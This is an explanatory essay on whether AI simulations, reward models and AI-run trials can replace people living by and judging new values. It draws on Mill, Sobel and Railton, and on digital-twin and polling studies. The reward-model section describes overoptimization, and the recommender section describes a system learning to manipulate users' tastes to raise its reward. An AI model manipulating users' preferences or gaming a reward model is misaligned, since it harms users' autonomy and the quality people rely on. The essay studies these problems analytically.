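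An AI system trained on human writing might share a reader's sense of humour more closely than the reader's neighbour does. It seems less likely to share anyone's enjoyment of soup on a cold day, which depends on having a body that gets cold and hungry. In either case, people could find out only by comparing its responses with their own. If its ratings of a thousand familiar songs matched theirs, it would be a useful guide to more songs of the same kind. Its ratings might not match theirs for a new style of music, and people would have to listen to that music to find out.

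People would face the same limit if AI systems had experiences that were good or bad for them. People couldn't learn what those experiences were like from their own feelings, and a person's enjoyment of a song would be weak evidence that an AI system would enjoy it.

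## Whether values can be found without people living by them

People who disagree often still have to decide together how to raise children or divide up work, and those decisions depend on their values, meaning what they think makes a life good or an action right. If an AI system could find out which values are right, it would replace a kind of human exploration that is slow and sometimes ruins lives. Whether it could do so depends partly on what makes a value right, which philosophers disagree about.

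### Mill's experiments of living

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for testing values by living by them. He argued that as long as people can be wrong, they need different "experiments of living" as well as different opinions. He thought people should be free to try unusual ways of life that don't harm others, so that the worth of each can be "proved practically".

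Mill accepted that customs are evidence of what earlier people learned from experience. But he thought their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it, as Swan (2007) notes in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*. A custom may also suit most people but not everyone. The same problems affect an AI system that learned about life from those people's records.

In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's own life as the model of such an experiment. His father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. Reading Bentham in 1821 gave Mill "an object in life; to be a reformer of the world", as he wrote in his autobiography (quoted in Levine's *John Stuart Mill, Stoic*), and he came to identify his own happiness with that aim. Five years later, he asked himself whether he would be happy if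 all the reforms he wanted came about at once, realised he wouldn't, and became depressed. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover and, as *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* describes, led him to see the cultivation of character and feeling as essential to a good life.

Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes Anderson's test for a conception of the good (a view of what makes a life go well). The person living by the conception has to find it compelling, and it has to explain both why they fell into a crisis and why they recovered. Bentham's conception failed this test in Mill's life.

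Mill's life is only one experiment, and its result can be explained in several ways. His father had started him on Greek at three and worked him hard for years, so exhaustion might explain the crisis. Mill also remained a utilitarian, so he may have refuted only Bentham's version of the theory, or only the idea that people become happy by aiming at happiness. Settling these doubts would require looking at more people who had lived by Bentham's principles under different conditions.

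Ryan Muldoon, whom Schliesser also discusses, extends Mill's idea to whole groups, which can learn over many years how people with different values can live together. He reads Mill as saying that people's views of the good are better justified when fewer people share the same one. Like the case for independent explorers, this view would count against millions of people taking moral advice from the same AI model.

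### What a defender of replacement has to deny

Mill's and Anderson's ideas can be turned into an argument against the strong form of the replacement claim:

1. A conception of the good implies something about how people will find life when they live by it. For example, they should be able to go on thinking it worthwhile.
2. How they do find it is therefore part of the evidence for or against that conception.
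3. Records of other ways of life don't settle how people will find a new one.
4. AI systems can't supply the missing evidence by living that way themselves.
5. So some people have to live by a new conception of the good before anyone can know whether it is right.

Defenders of the strong form have to reject at least one of the first four steps. They could reject the first two by saying that people can discover what is good by reasoning, and that the result, like an equation in algebra, can be true even if people dislike it. They could reject step 3 by claiming that a good enough model of people could predict their responses. To reject step 4, they would need AI systems whose experience of a way of life resembles a person's, and that resemblance is hard to establish even for an experience as simple as tasting soup.

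A commenter on Schliesser's post made a different objection, that people must agree on a goal before trial and error can show how to reach it. A trial might show that a village school makes people happier, but not that happiness is what matters. Mill's crisis is a partial answer, because he fully accepted Bentham's goal, then changed his mind after trying to live by it. Someone could still argue that a goal may be right even if nobody can bear to live by it.

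### A household that nobody has tried

Suppose a town is deciding whether to encourage a new kind of household that nobody has ever lived in. Four adults live together and raise their children jointly. Two earn money while the other two look after the home, and they swap every year.

An AI system might offer the town arguments, such as that the arrangement divides paid and unpaid work more fairly than most marriages do. It might also forecast consequences, including what the households would earn, how much a year at home would damage a career, and how often the groups would break up. Finally, it might claim to know whether the people who live there would think, after ten or twenty years, that it was a good way to live.

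The town could examine an argument immediately, and it could check a forecast of earnings by waiting to see what people earned. People's verdict on a way of life is harder to replace. Even if the town correctly forecasts that people will say they are satisfied, it still won't know what they will value about the life, or whether they are right to value it. How much their verdict matters depends on what makes a way of life good.

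### If moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks

On a strict form of moral realism, some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) discusses David Enoch's example of a watch. A watch shows the time but doesn't determine it, so a watch with a flat battery is wrong. For a strict realist, people's moral reactions are like watches. They can be informative, but a better instrument could replace them.

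The replacement claim is most plausible on this view. An AI system that reasoned better than people might notice that two of their principles conflict, or follow an argument further than anyone has. People have sometimes changed their moral views through argument, without first trying a new way of life. Much of the case against slavery appealed to principles that slaveholders already applied to themselves. An AI system might work out, without any experiment, that people who bring a child into the world have a duty to ensure that the child has carers who will stay.

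It would be hard to know that the system was right, though, because no tool can check a moral argument the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Philosophers usually test a moral theory against people's considered reactions to particular cases. An AI system trained on human writing has learned those reactions, so its agreement with them is only weak evidence that it is right. If it disagreed, people would have to decide whether it had noticed something they had missed or made a mistake.

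People need facts to apply even a correct principle. The town could know that children need carers who will stay and still not know whether a child would feel abandoned when two of the four adults went back to work. To find out, someone has to observe children in such households or predict their reactions from what is known about other children. So a realist can also learn from people who try the new arrangement, but only ordinary facts. The better the AI system's forecasts, the fewer people would have to try it.

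Kraut (2024) describes living our lives as "something no machine can do for us". He was discussing a thought experiment, not AI, and his point is about what makes a life good rather than how anyone finds that out. Even if he is right, an AI system might find out what makes a life good, though people would still have to live by the answer.

### If value depends on people's attitudes

Subjectivists about well-being think that something is good for a person because she has the right kind of desire for it. In Sobel's terms, her desires "ground" what is good for her instead of merely tracking it. This is a form of response-dependence, the idea that people's responses to something can give it a quality, such as making a soup delicious.

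A survey would be enough for the town if only people's present attitudes counted. But Sobel points out that someone may have no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, and would still benefit from eating some. Present attitudes are an even poorer guide to whether people would benefit from a household that nobody has lived in.

Perhaps, then, what counts is the attitude people would have after living in a four-adult household. There may already be a fact about what that attitude would be, which an AI system could in principle predict. But the members of a household influence one another for years, and so do their neighbours. Four-adult households might become a source of pride in one town and a joke in the next, depending on who joined first, just as the same songs succeeded in some Music Lab worlds and failed in others. An AI system could then estimate how often each outcome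 would occur, but there would be no single attitude to predict.

The claim that AI systems' experiments can replace human exploration is weakest if only attitudes that people actually form can make a way of life good for them. A similar problem arises if some values exist only within a practice. Before football existed, nobody could be a good goalkeeper or fully describe one. What it means to be a good third parent might likewise become clear only after the households had spent years quarrelling and compromising. An AI system could suggest initial rules, but the standard for judging those rules would develop as people used them.

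Enoch asks subjectivists why it should matter whether desires are well informed if desires determine what is good. If a watch determined the time, he argues, nobody would have a reason to change its battery. Sobel replies that the information is about the option, not about an independent fact of what is good. In a careful test of ice creams, the tasters clean their palates between flavours and are about equally hungry each time, so they get an accurate impression of each flavour. Whoever runs the test doesn't have to know which flavour they ought to prefer. Enoch defended his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

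If Sobel is right, an AI system could improve people's judgment without replacing it. It could correct the townspeople's mistaken beliefs about shared households, or describe the daily routine in detail, and let them decide what they prefer. Some philosophers have gone much further and imagined a person who knows everything about every option.

### The adviser who has lived every life

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. If he were fully informed, he wouldn't want to drink it. But a fully informed person also has different needs. He wouldn't look up when a film starts, because he would already know, though an ordinary person should.

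Peter Railton's account avoids this difficulty by having the informed person advise his actual self. On this account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. In *Facts and values* (2003), Railton limits his subject to non-moral goodness, such as what makes a life good to lead. His account is therefore about whether the new household would be good for its members, and doesn't settle what they owe their children.

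Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains that such an account is attractive partly because it ties a person's good to something in that person. It also seems to let an AI system explore on the person's behalf. Suppose Anna, who lives in the town, is wondering whether to join a four-adult household. The system could simulate her spending ten years there and ten years in an ordinary marriage, then ask the simulated Anna what the real one should do. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. Under his "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

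Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author explain, he starts from the claims that some lives can be assessed only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can prevent a person from experiencing another without bias. After ten years in a household of four adults, the simulated Anna might find a marriage lonely when someone who had only ever been married would not. If she tried the marriage first, the household might seem crowded.

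The natural remedy is for the system to erase her memories after each life, so that she comes to the next one fresh, and restore them all at the end. But she would then judge every life from a new point of view formed by all of them together. Remembering a quiet marriage alongside a dozen more dramatic lives might be nothing like being content in it. Sobel adds that the process might drive her mad, or make ordinary life seem so limited that she thought her real self would be better off dead. She might also give different advice at different ages, with no obvious reason to prefer one age's advice to another's.

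Sobel (quoted in Murphy 1999) argues that the limitations this process removes help shape our ability to value things as we do. Anna has one life, so joining the household means giving something else up. Someone who had lived both ways might not feel that loss, but the real Anna has to weigh it.

Rosati (1995) has two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that Anna may not care about what her adviser cares about. Suppose a man often tells his friends about their faults. His adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the man has none, the adviser's empathetic wishes may not move him. It would be like telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him loves it.

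Her second objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves a person's tastes much as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would remain to prefer either. For example, if shared households made people less jealous, the version of Anna who could fully appreciate living in a shared household might no longer be able to appreciate an exclusive marriage.

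### What the defenders reply

Norlin thinks Rosati shows how puzzling such an adviser is, but not that one couldn't exist. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require the person to know everything about her options, not to the view that Anna's good is what she would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. An AI system could help Anna get closer to knowing that much, but it wouldn't have lived every life for her.

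Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the worry about caring by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If Anna is jealous but wishes she weren't, she has a reason to listen to a less jealous adviser. This doesn't help if she has no such wish. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, also limits the adviser to reasonably wanting Anna to want only what it could reliably explain to her. If only people who had lived in such a household could see its value, even a perfectly informed adviser might be unable to give her a good reason to want it.

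Other defenders say that the adviser doesn't have to be perfect. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and rejects the premise that the adviser must never make a mistake, since any method of judging can go wrong. People compare lives imperfectly all the time. One commenter notes that it is easy to say whether a day spent reading a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. The philosopher Anton Tupa, whom gwern also discusses, goes further and denies that the adviser has to adopt each life's point of view, because facts about the life are enough.

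These replies work well for easy comparisons. The choice between a marriage and a shared household is harder, because each may change what Anna cares about. Another commenter suggests that if informed versions of Anna disagreed about which to recommend, the two lives might not be comparable. It would be useful for an AI system to tell her this, but she would still have to choose.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament. The AI system would simulate many versions of Anna that had developed in different ways, and let them vote and make trades. No one version would have to live every life, so the parliament would avoid the problems with amnesia. It would also provide a way to combine conflicting advice, but the result could depend on the rules. Suppose three versions of Anna vote on a shared household, a marriage and living alone:

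| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Shared household | Marriage | Living alone |
| Version B | Marriage | Living alone | Shared household |
| Version C | Living alone | Shared household | Marriage |

Two of the three versions prefer the shared household to marriage, two prefer marriage to living alone, and two prefer living alone to the shared household. Whatever the parliament chooses, a majority prefers another option. Trading might break the deadlock if some versions feel more strongly than others, but someone would have to decide how to compare the strength of their feelings.

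The post's most important reply is that a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, while a method for finding it out only has to be accurate enough. This reply shows that simulation can still be useful, but it also weakens the case for doing without human trials. If the simulated Anna's advice doesn't define what is good for the real Anna, it can be wrong, and developers could check it only against people who had tried the real thing, as with predictions about new dishes. If the advice did define her good, it would need no such check, but it would face Sobel's and Rosati's objections in full.

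The post also warns that accurate simulations might deserve moral concern. If the simulated versions of Anna were conscious, the system would have avoided experimenting on people in the town by experimenting on simulated people who hadn't agreed to it.

After criticising the idea of a perfectly informed adviser, Sobel went on to defend subjectivism, including in his book *From Valuing to Value* (2016), so his criticism isn't a defence of strict realism. A person's attitudes could determine what is good for her even if no single version of her could survey all the lives she might lead.

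### Who judges the experiment

Before Mill wrote about experiments of living, Robert Owen tried a new form of work at New Lanark, a Scottish village built around cotton mills. According to Schliesser, Owen educated and housed his workers better than was usual, and delayed child labour so that children could develop first. Owen believed this would make them far more productive, and the village was very profitable. He called it an experiment and declared its principles "universal", but he didn't publish his methods or data.

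Owen designed and judged the experiment, while the workers lived in it. The profits confirmed his forecast that better conditions would raise output, but they didn't show whether the workers thought life in the village was a good way to live. Asking them might not have settled that either, because they had learned Owen's principles there from an early age. An AI system that designed the town's new households, correctly forecast their incomes and declared them a success would be in Owen's position.

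Anthropic says it wants its AI model, Claude, to treat ethics as an open inquiry and to bring the same rigour and humility to moral questions as to empirical ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values the company intends Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Downes (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, quotes a passage that avoids assuming any particular account of ethics and describes it as a domain "we are mutually discovering". This is closer to Mill's attitude than to Owen's. But "mutually" leaves open who contributes what, and an AI system could supply most of the arguments and forecasts while still depending on people for the final judgement.

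The town can act before settling what makes values right. It could let a few dozen volunteers form shared households and leave when they liked. A realist would learn how the children fare, a subjectivist would learn what attitudes people form, and anyone who had built a simulated adviser could check its predictions. The volunteers would probably be unusually keen on the idea, so their approval alone wouldn't show that the arrangement suited everyone.

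The children in these households couldn't volunteer, and Mill defended experiments of living only where they didn't harm others, so forecasts would be especially useful here. If an AI system could use what is known about other families to show that one version of the household was likely to break up within two years, the town could rule it out before any child lived in it.

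## Simulated people, learned reward models and experiments on people

Before any volunteers moved into a four-adult household, the town could ask simulated residents what they thought of it. Companies already sell such simulations to firms that want to know how customers will react. Developers can also train a reward model on people's past judgments, or let an AI system experiment on real people and record their responses. If any of these methods gave reliable answers about new things, people would have much less exploring to do.

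### Answering as somebody else

Developers simulate a person by giving a language model information the person has shared about themselves, such as an interview or survey answers. They then instruct the model to answer a new question as that person would. Researchers call this simulation a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulated twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI first interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, and the researchers withheld from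 the model the answers it had to predict.

When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. To allow for this inconsistency, researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by this figure and call the result normalised accuracy.

| Method of prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
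| Twin based on demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin based on the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin based on the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The first version of the study, which used interviews and an older model, reported a normalised accuracy of 85%. Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% without any knowledge of the individual, so such figures overstate how much of a person the twin captures. The best twins close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

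Normalised accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer both times 82% of the time. A twin that always gives the usual answer will match them 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 90/82, or 110%.

The twins succeed partly because the interviews already contain some of the answers. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answer about one in ten of the survey questions and allow the model to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no boss. This works for experiences the person has already had and described.

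Choices in the economic games were harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most information were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The twins chose the most profitable option too often, and two hours of talking about their lives hadn't revealed how people would act when generosity cost them money.

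Three of the study's authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, though only after designing the study and collecting the data. They write that their findings don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

### Questions that people haven't answered before

The General Social Survey has asked many of its questions for decades, so it offers little evidence about how people respond to anything new. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public data set of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, and invited the same people back for 19 new studies. The people and their digital twins were given the same tasks, such as deciding whether to share an article or apply for a job.

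Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins scored 75% on a measure of accuracy where random answers scored 63%. A model given only demographic facts did just as well, and one given no information about the person scored 73%. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer estimated the population's average about as well as the average answer of ten people would.

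Twins can look better on familiar tests. People tend to stay with an option already selected for them, which psychologists call a default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model probably picked up the classic result from its training text. If so, it had learned what psychologists published about people, which wouldn't help it predict the result of an experiment nobody has run.

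Most of these tests used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues trained specifically on human behaviour (*Centaur*, 2024). It did worse, perhaps because it builds on a weaker language model. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism. A restaurant that only wants to know which soup will sell can accept this, but without a mechanism it is hard to tell in advance which new soups are too unusual for the prediction to be trustworthy.

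Park and colleagues' twins may have done better because they used a newer model and richer interviews, or because the questions were closer to what the model already knew. Running the newer twins on Peng's 19 studies would help distinguish these explanations.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, published their predictions before the real answers existed, so the model could not have memorised them. They built simulated twins of 1,271 people who had taken a survey in the Baltimore area in 2025, and had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new in 2026. Then 1,161 residents answered the real survey.

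The twins ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. They did even better (0.88) at predicting which questions would separate city residents from those in the surrounding county. They poorly predicted which questions people would disagree about most (0.31), and barely predicted differences between conservatives and liberals (0.08).

The failure on ideology is less serious than it looks, because conservatives and liberals barely differed on these questions. When Bafna and colleagues split the real respondents into random halves, agreement between the halves was only 0.35 for ideology. It was 0.92 for disagreement, so the failure on disagreement came from the model.

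Individual answers could be far off. The twins predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had. The questions were new to the survey, but they covered subjects familiar to the residents, such as opening windows. A question about a way of living that nobody has tried would be a harder test.

Simulations do best at predicting which of several treatments will have the biggest effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, but the predicted effects were typically almost five times too large. A simulation can therefore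 help researchers choose which message to try first, even if its estimates are too inaccurate to judge whether that message is worth sending.

Commercial tests are at an earlier stage. Gallup, which is working with Simile, found that its first results were close enough to real answers, particularly on topics related to the original interviews, to continue. Little is known about how digital twins respond to new adverts and product claims, according to *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026).

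Better language models may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3% on new questions, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), however, compared successive releases in ten product lines and found that the newest release scored clearly lower in five. It also tested fourteen models that give a probability for each possible answer, and all of them predicted a person's answers less well than the frequencies of other people's answers did.

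### Too much agreement and too little change

In 2026, the polling organisation Pew Research Center used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate each of several thousand members of its survey panel. It chose this design partly so that simulated people with similar profiles could still answer differently (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points (Pew Research Center, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026).

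The twins agreed with one another far more than real people do. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports, for example, that 98% of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

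This matters for exploration even when the average is right. Suppose 10% of people would love a bitter new drink and everyone else would dislike it. If every twin gives the typical response, the simulation will show no demand for the drink, even though that 10% could keep a café in business. Simulations could also miss a new way of life that suits only a few people.

Pew's errors were also larger for some groups. They averaged 16 points for Republicans and 14 for Democrats, and 15 for Black adults and 12.5 for White adults. Real polls are less precise for smaller groups, which may explain part of the racial gap but not the partisan one. Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes. More detailed information may help, because in Park and colleagues' study the gaps between groups were no larger than the differences in people's own consistency.

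A simulation of the town's households would also have to predict how people change their minds. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. The researchers tested whether six language models could predict the second set of answers.

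When the models were given a person's real starting view, five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction. But they changed their answers more often and by smaller amounts than people did, and they mostly overestimated how many people would end up neutral. When they also had to infer the starting view, their predictions failed. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) similarly found that simulated people were too easily influenced by the opinions around them.

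Such errors can build up. Pohl and colleagues warn that in a simulation with many rounds, each round starts from views the model generated in the previous one, so the simulated group moves steadily away from any real one. Simulating ten years of neighbours and housemates influencing one another would take many rounds.

Peng and colleagues mention that simulations could explore harmful situations without putting anyone at risk. This is an advantage over human trials, but developers can't check these simulations without exposing people to the harm.

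### What a reward model learns from choices

Unlike a digital twin, a reward model usually doesn't imitate anyone in particular. To train one, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score $r$, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit people's choices. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The prediction is the same for scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference matters. So a model trained on comparisons between bad soups can learn which ones are better without learning that they are all bad.

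The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection. A language model writes $n$ answers, and the reward model scores them and picks the highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. As $n$ grows, the chosen answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects true quality. They describe how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write by a distance

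$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

True quality, with the average unselected answer set at zero, then follows the curve

$$R(d) = d(a - bd).$$

Here $a$ reflects how much selection helps at first, and $b$ how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel that benefit. Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and the benefit is gone at twice that distance. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, quality peaks at $d = 5$ and returns to zero at $d = 10$.

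Best-of-n selection couldn't reach those distances in practice, since even $d = 5$ would require choosing from about 200 billion answers. But with a less accurate reward model, the decline starts much sooner. The table compares the two cases, using invented values of $b$.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True quality if $b = 0.1$ | True quality if $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
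| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.16 |

In the last column, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a much worse result than choosing from 43, even though the reward model scores the winner higher. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning against a reward model follows a slightly different curve, $d(a - b\log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

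Random mistakes alone needn't make true quality fall. If a score consists of true quality plus equally variable, normally distributed noise, half of any gain in the score is real, so true quality keeps rising. A plausible reason for the fall is that the reward model makes larger mistakes on unusual answers. A reward model that has learned from ordinary recipes that people like butter may give its highest score to a dish that is almost entirely butter. Searching for high scores leads away from the examples people have judged and toward unusual answers, where new discoveries would also be.

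Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges, because measuring true quality with people would have required too many judgments. The experiment therefore shows how far a small reward model's scores depart from a larger one's. People might reject the strange answers sooner, or be fooled by the same tricks.

Later work extends the result but has a similar limitation, because its judges are also models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found the same kind of decline in methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law that includes the amount of preference data and closely fits their experiments, which again used a large reward model as the judge.

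Training reward models on more judgments does help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the selected answers, while going over the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve them.

Developers can save human effort by having a language model compare the answers or mark them against a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "states the cooking time" and "tastes good". A program can check the first criterion. An AI judging the second has the same trouble with new dishes as a reward model. People can read and correct a rubric, which is hard to do with a reward model's internal workings. But they still have to decide which criteria to include and how much each counts, and check the marks by tasting some of the winning dishes.

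### When AI systems experiment on people

An AI system can collect new responses from people instead of predicting them. Park and colleagues' AI interviewer did this on a modest scale. People had chosen the main questions, and it chose follow-up questions during the interviews. In pilot tests, its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as transcripts from trained human interviewers.

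A more ambitious system could work like the yeast laboratory, with volunteers in place of yeast. It would propose a thousand dishes, use digital twins to rank them, offer the top twenty to tasters and use the results to propose more. Bafna and colleagues' results suggest that twins are best at ranking. The system should also serve a few dishes that the twins ranked low, because otherwise nobody would find out which good ones had been ranked too low.

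Recommender systems on video and music sites already run trials of a kind. The system shows a video, the user watches or skips it, and the system uses the response to choose the next one. As in Silver and Sutton's cake example, people both undergo the trial and judge it, but watching a video may also change what they like.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this problem. Developers usually model a person's preferences as a fixed reward function, which leaves out such changes. If $\theta_t$ stands for the user's preferences at time $t$ and $a_t$ for what the system shows, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment is maximising

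$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t).$$

It can raise this total by choosing videos that suit the user, or by changing the user's tastes so that she is easier to please. Suppose a woman gets 5 points of enjoyment from a documentary and 3 from a video of people arguing. After she watches ten videos of people arguing, her tastes change, and she gets 2 points from a documentary and 8 from an argument video. The table shows her total for 100 videos.

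| What the system shows | By her tastes at the time | By her original tastes | By her changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documentaries | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| 100 arguments | 750 | 300 | 800 |

A system that learns by trial and error will learn to manipulate a person with arguments if it looks far enough ahead, even if no one programs it to. Every response it records is still genuine. The study finds that common ways of training recommenders and reward models come closest to objectives that reward this kind of influence or reward keeping people's preferences from changing.

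Judging everything by her original tastes would prevent the manipulation, but it would also penalize the system for helping her learn to enjoy jazz. Developers can at least measure how much the system changes people's tastes. They could show a randomly chosen group of users videos picked without the recommender, then compare their tastes with other users' a year later. People would still have to decide whether they welcomed the system's influence.

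Such trials also raise the question of consent. Park and colleagues' participants knew that an AI system was interviewing them, gave informed consent and received $60, and a university ethics board had approved the study. Someone watching videos at home may have accepted a website's general terms without knowing that a particular video was a test. Asking for permission before every video would be impractical, but a site could ask users whether they want to take part in experiments and let them withdraw at any time.

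When a trial may change what people want, asking for their approval afterwards isn't enough. The woman who has come to love arguments might say she is glad the system showed them to her, but her answer would reflect the tastes the system gave her. Her permission means more if she gives it beforehand, knowing that her tastes may change.

Using a digital twin also needs the real person's consent, since the twin can answer questions that the person might have refused. Park and colleagues' participants consented to the use of their interviews only for academic research. A company with looser consent terms could ask a twin about the person's health or marriage without that person knowing.

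### How quickly the answers go out of date

Even a perfect record of people's responses only shows what they thought when they responded. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) compares real and simulated approval of President Trump over time. Real approval was 47% in February 2025, 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April 2026. Simulated approval was 46% in both January and April 2026.

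The twins seem to have relied on information from early 2025, but that explains only part of their error. They put approval among Republicans at 88%, which is 19 points above the real figure for April and higher even than the real figure at the start (84%). This fits the finding in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) that twins exaggerate differences between groups. Old information and stereotyping both pushed the estimate up.

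The real figures also show how hard it is to predict how long such records will stay accurate. Approval fell by seven points between February and April 2025, then stood at 40% in both April and October. A record from February was therefore badly out of date within about two months, while one from April was still right six months later. A developer could not have told from the records themselves which one would last. Opinions of a president probably change faster than most tastes, but a food scare can change what people want to eat within days.

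One remedy is to combine simulated answers with a small number of fresh human ones. Suppose a pollster has twins of a very large panel and asks $n$ of the real people a question. If 34% of them approve of the president and 46% of their own twins do, the pollster can lower the estimate for the whole panel by 12 points. With the best weighting, the result is about as precise as asking

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

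people without any twins, where $r$ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. At the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found on new tasks, 1,000 people with twins are worth about 1,040 without. At 0.64, which is roughly what Park and colleagues found on survey questions with ordered answers, they are worth about 1,700. So good twins could considerably reduce the number of people a pollster has to ask, but the saving is smallest for the new questions where it would help exploration most. The human answers also have to be recent, because a correction based on last year's answers would bring the twins up to date only as far as last year.
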